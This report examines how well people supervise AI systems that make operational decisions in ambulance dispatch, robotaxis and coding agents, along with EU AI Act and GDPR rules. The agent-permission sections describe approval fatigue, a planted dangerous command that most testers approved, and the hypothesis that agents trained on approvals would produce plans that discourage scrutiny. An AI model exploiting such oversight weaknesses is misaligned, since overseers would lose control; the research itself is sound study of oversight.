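# Logging, incident reporting and liability when a person supervises AI operational decisions

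## What does it mean for a person to be in the loop?

An operational decision concerns how to run a service, such as whom to send, where, by which route, or whether to proceed. Ambulance services, police forces, delivery platforms and robotaxi companies make these decisions all day, and software now recommends or makes many of them. A person often still takes part. For example, a dispatcher may confirm that an ambulance should go, an officer may read a gunshot alert before a patrol car sets off, or a worker in a distant control room may tell a stopped driverless taxi that it can go round the roadworks. Engineers and lawyers call this having a human in the loop. The human supervisor is the person who approves the system's decisions, answers its queries, watches it or can override it.

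Companies and public bodies point to the supervisor as a safeguard, but "human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. Two dispatch rooms might use the same software. In one, the dispatcher hears the caller, reads the recommendation, disagrees and sends an ambulance anyway. In the other, the dispatcher sees the words "nurse line", has four seconds before the next call, and answers to a manager who counts disagreements. Both formally decide, but the second is a nominal human in the loop, meaning a supervisor who lacks the time, information, authority or incentive to change the result. If a caller dies, an investigator needs to know which kind of room took the call, and can't tell from the job title because it is the same in both.

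### Four places for a person

The most familiar place is approval. The software recommends, and nothing happens until the supervisor agrees.

When a person's role is to answer questions, the system still makes the decision and requests help only when it lacks something. A robotaxi that cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals might send pictures to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not drive it. The vehicle then uses the answer to plan its own path. A supervisor who watches the system, like the safety driver in a test car, may go hours without doing anything, because the system acts by default and the supervisor steps in only on noticing trouble. A reviewer checks decisions after the event, as when a clinician listens to last week's calls to find those the software misrouted.

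One service can use all four, and researchers group them in different ways. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight mainly by timing and purpose. In control, people or mechanisms act before or during a decision to prevent a failure. In oversight, people work afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. The paper also shows that the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human quality inspector at the end can be described as an automated line that a person oversees, or as a single system that includes a person. Management chooses the description, but the inspector has the same powers under either.

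Review is the place in the loop that people most easily forget, because the reviewer acts too late to help the caller whose ambulance never came. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight, and the second and third are forms of review. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer tracks the system's performance over many patients and eventually retrains it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. In a dispatch service, the systemic reviewer may have more influence than any dispatcher, because a change to the software alters the recommendation on every later call.

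### What makes the role real

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others: the person understands the system adequately, has the self-control to act on their own judgment, has the power to intervene, and has intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. For operational decisions, it helps to break these down into things an inspector could check in a control room: whether the person has enough time, information, competence and authority, and whether they can disagree without penalty.

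Time is the easiest to measure. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Chiodo and colleagues describe the sequence, drawing on the American accident investigators' report. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as another vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. She had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, so the late alert does not explain the whole failure. But the alert came too late to bring the driver into the decision. The car had also been driving itself for 19 minutes, during which she had nothing to do.

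A dispatcher who is given no information beyond the recommendation "nurse line" can only agree or guess. To have a reason to disagree, the dispatcher needs to know what the caller said and roughly how the software interpreted it, and at least part of that information has to come from outside the software. If the system's own summary is the only account of the call on the screen, the dispatcher responsible for noticing errors in that summary can't see them.

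A competent supervisor understands both the work and how the system behaves. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of oversight. Someone who knows emergency medicine thoroughly can still miss failures if they don't know that the software mishandles, for example, callers who speak through an interpreter. The competence required also depends on what the supervisor must do after finding an error. Chiodo and colleagues point out that many designs expect the person to correct a bad output and offer no way to simply abort. Correcting an output requires the supervisor to be as good at the task as the machine, whereas aborting only requires them to recognise a mistake.

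Authority is the power to change the result, not just to comment on it. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it. Working rules can also remove authority that a person formally has, for instance when a dispatcher may override the software only after reaching a shift manager by phone.

Penalties for disagreeing with the software are harder to see. The taxonomy of failures in Chiodo and colleagues' paper includes "lacking courage" among the human failures and inappropriate workplace requirements among the outside pressures, but it has no separate entry for an employer who penalizes disagreement, and it should. When a dispatcher follows a bad recommendation, the software, its maker and the managers who bought it also contributed to the error, whereas overriding a good recommendation is the dispatcher's own mistake,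 recorded with a time stamp. If the employer also requires a form for every override, or charts overrides by employee each month, agreeing becomes the sensible choice even for someone with real doubts.

Meeting one of these five conditions does not make up for missing another. For example, a person with full authority cannot use it in 0.2 seconds, and unlimited time does not help someone who cannot see the facts. Manheim and Homewood describe systems with such gaps as ones in which "humans are included to check a box". Even meeting all five conditions does not guarantee that the person will perform well, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Experiments are needed to measure how often they do so.

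### Counting what the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues model the logic of human oversight using the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, receive an answer and carry on. In their model, the program, T, is the AI system together with the procedure around it, and the oracle, f, is the person. The model does not require the person to be right, or even consistent. An intervention that the system did not request also counts as an answer.

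A question to the person is a *real query* if the computation can take different paths depending on the answer, and those paths do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The person may also have an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output, but the option to stop does not by itself make a query real.

| Arrangement | Real queries | What the person can change | Dispatch example |
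|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Whether the system's result takes effect | Accept "nurse line" or cancel it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the very end | The result itself, once | Read the recommendation, then choose ambulance or nurse line |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | What the system works from along the way, and so the result | Answer and correct the software during the call while it recalculates |

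In mathematical terms, a program under trivial monitoring computes the same function whoever is monitoring it. An endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the machine converts the problem into a single question for the person and adopts the answer as its output. An involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the machine may consult the person repeatedly. The paper gives the example of a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or involve the driver from the start in deciding where and when to travel.

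The four places do not match the three arrangements one to one. An approver is a trivial monitor if they can only accept or cancel, but performs an endpoint action if they can substitute another choice. A remote assistant who answers a series of questions is in an involved interaction, provided the answers make a difference. A reviewer has no part in computing the decision under review and can affect only later decisions.

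The scheme does not fully fit operational work in two places. First, the model treats a stop as the absence of an output, but in a dispatch room no output leaves a caller without help, and stopping a robotaxi in a live traffic lane has consequences of its own. Chiodo and colleagues do call the stop a crucial safety role, so "trivial" describes the person's influence on the computation, not the stakes. Second, they classify the Uber car as trivial monitoring, which is arguable because the safety driver could steer as well as brake, and so could change the car's path rather than only stop it.

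The number of queries is also a poor guide to the quality of supervision. Twenty yes-or-no questions are logically equivalent to one menu with 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, but a person can answer the questions and could never read the menu. A system may also ask its supervisor many questions and ignore or invert every answer. The definition suggests testing whether a query is real by rerunning a recorded case with a different human answer and checking whether the outcome changes. One changed outcome proves that the query was real. Proving that a query is not real is much harder, because no single example is enough and someone has to analyse the whole process.

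Chiodo and colleagues recommend more than trivial monitoring wherever possible and prefer involved interaction, because every real query reveals a little of what the machine is doing. They acknowledge that after a long exchange between person and machine, it is hard to establish whose contribution caused the result, even with every answer on record. They regard this trade-off between explanation and responsibility as unavoidable. Each question also takes seconds, so when emergency services handle a cardiac arrest call, a single well-informed choice at the end may be the better design.

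### A thousand calls

A person's formal role is a poor guide to results, as this invented example shows. Dispatch software recommends either "ambulance" or "nurse line" for each of 1,000 calls and is wrong on 20 of them. The dispatcher can choose either option, so this is an endpoint action. On 16 calls, the dispatcher makes an override, a choice that departs from the system's recommendation. Eight overrides correct an error, and the other eight replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Twelve of the software's errors remain and the dispatcher adds eight new ones, so 20 callers still get the wrong response.

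A manager who looks at the log sees an override rate of 1.6 per cent. It is tempting to conclude that the software must be good, since a trained person agreed with it 98.4 per cent of the time, or that the dispatcher must be asleep. Neither follows. With only two options, every override either repairs an error or creates one, so the arithmetic is short. If the software makes E errors and the dispatcher overrides n times, r of them correctly, the number of errors left is E + n − 2r. The override rate supplies n and nothing else. The same 16 overrides fit all of these cases:

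| Software errors | Errors repaired | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 16 | 36 |
| 200 | 16 | 0 | 184 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The log shows the same rate in every row, even though the software in the fourth row is ten times worse than in the first and the dispatcher in the second row is excellent. To tell the rows apart, someone needs the outcome record, meaning what later happened to the callers, for the 984 calls on which the dispatcher and the software agreed as well as the 16 on which they disagreed.

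The formula also implies that a supervisor reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is hard to achieve when the software is usually correct. Someone who reversed recommendations at random would create an error 49 times out of 50. The dispatcher in the example, whose overrides are right half the time, shows real skill by catching 40 per cent of the software's errors and spoiling under 1 per cent of its correct recommendations. The number of errors still does not fall, because the software made 980 correct recommendations and only 20 errors. A manager who responded by demanding more overrides could easily increase the number of errors.

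A real role can therefore be useless, at least by this count. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a dispatcher who clicked "accept" a thousand times would also have left 20 errors. Those errors would have affected partly different people, though, and the kind of error matters as much as the number. Sending an ambulance for a sprained ankle wastes an hour of a crew's time, while sending a heart attack patient to the nurse line may kill them. If the eight errors the dispatcher corrected were all of the deadly kind and the eight new ones were all of the wasteful kind, the dispatcher was well worth having, but neither the override rate nor the error total would show it.

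### Whom the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides most duties between two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work, under its own authority. In the example, the software firm is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. If the ambulance service builds its own tool, it has both roles. The dispatcher has neither role because they are an employee.

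The heaviest duties attach to systems that the Act calls high-risk. Its Annex III lists these by use, and four entries matter for operational decisions:

- **Emergency dispatch** (point 5(d)): systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, or that dispatch police, firefighters and medical aid or set their priorities.
- **Infrastructure** (point 2): safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
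- **Policing** (point 6): five uses, namely assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim, polygraphs and similar tools, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during an investigation or prosecution.
- **Work** (point 4(b)): among other things, systems that allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate performance.

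Adding a supervisor does not take a system off this list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". One of the high-risk examples is software that flags life-threatening calls in a waiting queue while the human call-taker keeps the decision. The person's role can matter indirectly, because the Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and do no profiling, and the way people use an output helps to show whether a task is preparatory. A tool that only transcribes a poor-quality call falls outside the entry. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, and as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, it is not binding and will not be when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a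 binding interpretation of the Act.

None of the five uses in point 6 covers deciding where to send a patrol car, but point 5(d) includes the police as an emergency service. The European Commission reads point 5(d) to cover systems that work without any emergency call, if their specific purpose is to decide when or where responders go. On that reading, a gunshot-alert product is probably high-risk if it is sold for directing patrol cars, but probably not if it is sold for mapping a year's gun crime. The infrastructure entry covers software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic, but not an analytics platform that only offers insights into traffic flow. It applies only if the user is an entity that a member state has formally identified as critical.

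Robotaxis are mostly exempt from these rules. The Act treats AI in regulated products separately, through Annex I, and lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of that annex. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems in Section B products. Legislators plan to add matching requirements to the vehicle laws later, so for now transport law determines what a robotaxi company must log or report.

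The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, delayed the high-risk duties. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027, while those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley puts the delays at 16 months and 12 months respectively. The European Union's main stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

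Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply to that type only once its design changes significantly. Where the intended users are public authorities, provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A public ambulance service that buys an existing dispatch product in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the duties apply, and a private courier platform with an unchanged allocation system has no deadline. Few providers leave such software unchanged for that long, so much will depend on how large an update must be to count as a significant change.

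## How well do people catch a system's mistakes?

In September 2018 the Copenhagen ambulance service began a trial of software that processed emergency calls as they happened and alerted the dispatcher when a caller seemed to be describing a cardiac arrest. An early alert could save lives, because a dispatcher who recognises an arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The software recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When it crossed a threshold, a random number determined whether the alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or stayed hidden. The alert gave no reasons, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the tool as its example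 of unexplained medical AI. Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once.

Over 16 months the software processed 169,049 calls, and the researchers randomised whether dispatchers saw each of 5,242 alerts. They used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to identify the correct alerts, excluded cases such as calls where someone had already started chest compressions, and analysed the remaining 654 arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 per cent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15), and recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

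Across all the calls, though, the software had recognised more arrests than the dispatchers:

| Across 169,049 calls | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,110 arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly left alone | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and suggest more training. The bottom row of the table makes the dispatchers' response look more reasonable. Arrests made up only 0.7 per cent of calls, so false alarms on 2.6 per cent of the other calls produce roughly 4,400 false alerts, compared with about 940 true ones. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 per extra arrest. Many services would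 accept that, since it adds only 2.7 per cent to the number of ambulances sent. But how many wasted journeys to accept for each extra arrest recognised is a policy choice, and the trial's instructions left it to individual dispatchers.

The trial also did not prove the alerts useless. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts were already at 90.5 per cent, so a gain that large was impossible. A rough calculation from the counts is consistent with any effect from a loss of two points to a gain of seven.

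The software is now eight years old, so its accuracy is mainly of historical interest. Later research has mostly measured software rather than dispatchers working with it. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials. Eleven built models from past records, and none of these tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. One later evaluation of cardiac arrest software, by Byrsell and others, found that it recognised 86 per cent of arrests, with a median time of 72 seconds against the dispatchers' 94. A 2023 follow-up in the review found that the arrests missed by software already in use often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. A human listener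 would struggle with many of the same calls, which limits how much a supervisor can add.

### Trust, attention and skill

A supervisor may miss a machine's error because they trust the machine, their attention has drifted, or they no longer know the work well enough to notice it. These causes need different remedies. A rest break restores attention, for example, but doesn't bring back medical knowledge that has faded from disuse.

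Automation bias is misplaced trust in an automated system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research showing that it affects experts too. People sometimes fail to act because no alert appeared, and sometimes follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it.

In the second randomised dispatch trial, seeing the software's advice strongly affected dispatchers' choices. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at two Swedish dispatch centres from February 2021 to December 2024. It covered moments when an ambulance came free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for it. Software scored each patient's risk, and a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw which patient had the highest score. The dispatcher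 then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient. Dispatchers chose the highest-scoring patient 54.0 per cent of the time when the software's pick was hidden and 80.9 per cent of the time when it was visible.

Much of that shift was sensible, because the software's picks were better than the dispatchers' own. But dispatchers seem to have shown automation bias in how they treated a colour code beside the advice, which was red when the software was confident and orange when it was not. Spangler and colleagues judged each choice by the vital signs later recorded by the ambulance crew or, failing that, the hospital. By that standard, the software's pick was right in 78.5 per cent of the red cases and 67.4 per cent of the orange ones. Dispatchers followed it in 81.7 per cent of the red cases and almost as often, 80.3 per cent, in the orange ones, even though the orange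 marker was a direct cue to check harder.

The Swedish researchers did not plant any errors, so their trial cannot show how often dispatchers would accept plainly wrong advice. Green cites a field study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers who were supposed to check the computer's matches believed them three times as often as the matches were correct.

The clearest measurement of fading attention comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on people supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using other tools. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it acts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what was under test.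 Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

These figures may understate how well people catch mistakes, because the testers were not risking their own code and those who reached 50 requests may already have been fast clickers. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, even if people took more care when the danger was real, the 13.6 per cent figure would have to rise a great deal before their review could count as a safeguard. The testers were also failing early in their sessions, before they were likely to be very tired.

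Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how automation takes over routine work, so people get less practice but must still handle the rare and difficult cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review studies linking long use of automation to weaker vigilance, pattern recognition and critical thinking. They also cite a brain-recording study that found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that those people had become worse writers.

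The Swedish trial provides a more direct check, although it was designed to test whether dispatchers would learn from the software and improve when its advice was hidden. Over nearly four years, they neither improved nor declined. The odds of a correct unaided choice changed by a factor of 1.00 per month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.01. This is mildly reassuring for services where people keep deciding some cases unaided. The evidence is weak, however, because a monthly factor of 0.98, the low end of that interval, would cut the odds by more than half over the whole trial. The result also does not apply to a control room where the software advises on every case.

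### People also reject good advice

The Swedish dispatchers lost accuracy by disagreeing with the software as well as through automation bias, so making supervisors more sceptical would not be a complete remedy. With advice, they sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3 per cent of situations, against 62.5 per cent without it. Choosing at random would have scored 55.7 per cent, and following the software every time would have scored 72.2 per cent. Dispatchers departed from the advice in about 126 of the 660 situations in which they saw it, and made about 26 fewer correct choices than if they had always followed it. As in the earlier example of 1,000 calls, their overrides were wrong more often than right and made the service worse.

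These numbers are uncertain. The 5.8-point benefit of advice is borderline significant, and Spangler and colleagues say that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can move it to either side of the significance threshold. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. Some dispatchers seem to have rerun comparisons when the software withheld its advice, which would suggest that they wanted it. Vital signs are an imperfect measure of who needs an ambulance most, so some "wrong" overrides may have been based on something a nurse had heard on the phone.

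In Copenhagen, dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests while a correct alert was on the screen. Green reports that American judges often override risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and so detain more people. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

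The same people can trust a system too much in some cases and too little in others, because they can't tell its good advice from its bad. Encouraging people to trust the software more would have caught some of the cardiac arrests missed in Copenhagen, but it would also have made the London officers' decisions worse.

### Does requiring a supervisor make matters worse?

Green goes further and argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that an official keep discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. All of them rely on people being able to catch the machine's mistakes, but he finds that most of the evidence suggests they can't. If supervision doesn't work, he argues, requiring it makes a faulty system look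 safe enough to adopt, and front-line workers are blamed for its failures instead of the people who bought or built it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court worried that the scores might be inaccurate and biased, and relied on judges to correct for that. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. He argues that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case its quality matters and the judge's discretion won't fix it. He thinks an algorithm that officials trust only with frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned.

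*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that the person's strengths will simply add to the machine's. A 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited by Chiodo and colleagues, suggests that people are more willing to use an automated system when a human is in the loop, but that the human may make its decisions less accurate. If that result holds generally, it comes close to demonstrating Green's second point directly.

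The best reply to Green's critique comes from Gaube and colleagues, who accept that oversight fails easily and that some of it may be humanly impossible. They distinguish three goals that Green tends to treat as one. Handover, where a person takes over when the system breaks down or reaches its limits, is the least demanding. Error detection is harder, and synergy, where person and machine together outperform either alone, is the hardest. Most of Green's evidence concerns error detection and synergy. Handover matters even when those fail. In Copenhagen, the servers were too small for the load, so the software processed only three-quarters of the calls. The other 57,081 callers depended entirely on dispatchers who knew how to do the job.

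Gaube and colleagues also object to treating oversight as one person's judgment on one case. A dispatcher who takes two calls a month from people speaking through an interpreter won't notice that the software does badly with such callers, but someone reviewing a year of calls can. On this view, a supervisor's failure is usually a sign that the job was badly designed, with too little time, unclear responsibilities or no usable means of intervening.

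The reply counters the conclusion that supervisors are useless, but not Green's complaint about the policies, since a rule that only requires a person to be present does not require any of that design. The two sides are closer than they look, because an agency would have to measure harm prevented to apply Gaube and colleagues' own test, and Green wants agencies to show in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, that evidence supports the proposed supervision. He also wants the public to review and approve the case. They differ mainly on who carries the burden of proof, which on the evidence so far belongs with the deployer. The Swedish result doesn't fully support either side, because a dispatcher with software did better than a dispatcher alone but, by the trial's measure, worse than the software alone.

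### Agents that ask permission

Millions of people now routinely supervise software agents, which generates far more data on how people supervise machines than dispatch rooms do. In Claude Code, users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see. Like an override rate, that figure alone doesn't show whether users are checking, but Anthropic's planted-command experiment suggests that many are not. About 62 per cent of users have also, at some point, switched permission checks off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

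Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people's supervision of an agent changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

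Anthropic favours the view that experienced users who let an agent work and step in when something goes wrong are targeting their monitoring better, rather than neglecting it. New users, by its account, have little reason to interrupt because they inspect each action beforehand. The company therefore argues against any legal requirement that a person approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less convinced, pointing out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of steps proceed without intervening.

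Mitchell and colleagues think people tend to drift towards neglecting oversight. People using an agent have to guard against its errors while doing their own work, and its plans, commands and explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them. This leads to "approval fatigue". Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. The paper also suggests that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and plans that discourage scrutiny, which would make the problem worse. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the paper includes no measurements of it.

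One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the rise in interruptions may be a sign that some are doing so.

The interruption rate doesn't show how well people catch mistakes, because they interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because the user had got enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. A more useful measure would be the share of harmful actions that people stop when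 they approve each action, compared with when they watch and interrupt. The share for action-by-action approval is now estimated at 13.6 per cent, so users who abandon it lose less protection than it seems. Neither of the company's two publications has a comparable figure for watching and interrupting. Researchers could get one by planting dangerous actions in sessions that run without approvals and counting how many the user stops in time.

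It makes sense to sort actions by whether a person can undo them. Interrupting the system works when the damage is reversible, as it usually is for code under version control, but the deletion of a database with no backup has to be stopped beforehand. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, so approval could be limited to a small number of actions. People seem to look harder at rarer and weightier questions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, against 3 per cent of its individual requests, though some of those rejections will be matters of taste rather than caught errors. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who runs all his own coding without approvals but checks each action when the work touches other teams. His rule is sensible, though the anecdote comes from a vendor.

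Dispatch services should be careful about borrowing this pattern. Programmers can test an agent's output before anyone relies on it, but if a dispatcher watches software send ambulances and intervenes only when something looks wrong, the only nearby crew may already have left in the other direction.

### What helps

Several popular remedies have a poor record. Green's review covers experiments in which explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more. In another experiment, showing people how the model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. The Swedish colour code also failed. Better explanations or training might still work, but an agency that relies on either should have to show that it works with its own staff.

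**Limits on workload** are a logical response to the fall in refusals, from 17 to 5 per cent, as permission requests accumulated. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, which would also preserve skill. The evidence for these measures is indirect. People who had answered many requests did worse in the planted-command experiment, but testers were not randomly assigned fewer requests or more rest. Another way to cut the load is to send people only the uncertain cases. After their trial, Spangler and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had decided the confident half of cases and the dispatchers the rest. Accuracy would have been 71.8 per cent, about the same as obeying the software throughout and better than the 68.3 per cent that dispatchers achieved. However, this approach takes the person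 out of half the decisions, which a service might refuse to do for other reasons.

**Seeded test errors** are known mistakes that a deployer plants to see whether supervisors catch them. They are the best measuring tool available, because the tester already knows the right answer and doesn't have to wait for an outcome record. It is less clear whether seeding also keeps people alert. Mitchell and colleagues propose using a missed test error to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, but they report no trial of the idea. A live service would need to make sure that accepting a planted error could not hurt anyone, as the agent experiment did by changing only the text on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers can turn into a performance score and staff can learn to game. A dispatcher who expects planted errors may also start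 rejecting good advice to be safe.

**Delayed display of advice** has the most direct support as a way of changing how people decide. The supervisor records a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation, so the recommendation cannot anchor that first judgment. Laboratory research that Mitchell and colleagues draw on suggests that designs of this kind, which force people to think before they accept an answer, reduce over-reliance, though users may like them less. Neither dispatch trial tested the method. How much the added delay matters depends on the call. In Copenhagen the software's alert came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, and holding it back until the dispatcher had decided would have lost that time. The Swedish patients waited a median of 45 minutes for an ambulance to set out. Asking the dispatcher to choose a patient before seeing the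 software's recommendation would have added seconds to that wait and created a record of the dispatcher's independent judgment.

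## When does the law accept that a person took part in the decision?

A record of the dispatcher's independent judgment could also matter in court, because some legal rights depend on whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone far more tightly than decisions a person makes with its help. An organisation can therefore escape the restrictions by adding a supervisor, and a nominal supervisor costs much less than a real one. Courts, regulators and legislators have developed several tests for whether the supervisor's involvement counts as taking part in the decision.

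### What depends on the answer

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. People subject to these decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

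The rules are tighter for health data, which ambulance dispatch software can hardly avoid using. A solely automated decision based on health data also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Someone calling about a cardiac arrest can't realistically consent, least of all on the patient's behalf, so an ambulance service would need such a law to let its software decide alone. This requirement doesn't apply if a dispatcher really makes the decision.

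Many operational decisions fall outside Article 22. A police force that sends a patrol car to the source of a loud bang is usually not using an identifiable person's data to make a decision about them, and neither is a remote assistant who guides a robotaxi round roadworks. Article 22 matters most for emergency callers and platform workers.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) described this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. In October 2026, *Explaining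 automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described Article 22 as restricting decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

### When a score is the decision

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

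The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA reached the score.

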